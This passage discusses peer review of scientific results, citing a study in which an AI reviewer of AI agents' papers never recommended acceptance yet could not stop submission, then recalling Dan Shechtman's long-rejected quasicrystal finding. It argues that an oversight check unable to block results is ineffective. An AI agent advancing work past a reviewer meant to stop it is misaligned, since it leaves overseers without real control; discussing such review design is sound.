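Finally, the reviewer must be able to stop a result from advancing. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study never recommended acceptance, but the agents had to submit a paper anyway. A human reviewer in that position would have had just as little effect. A scientist who has to approve a result before a deadline, or whose employer counts only approvals, has little more power to stop it.

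Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct results. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that the accepted rules for crystals did not allow. Bisht and colleagues recall that other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, although it was correct and he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it in 2011. A reviewer who rejects a surprising result should therefore name the measurement that would change their mind, so that someone can make it.
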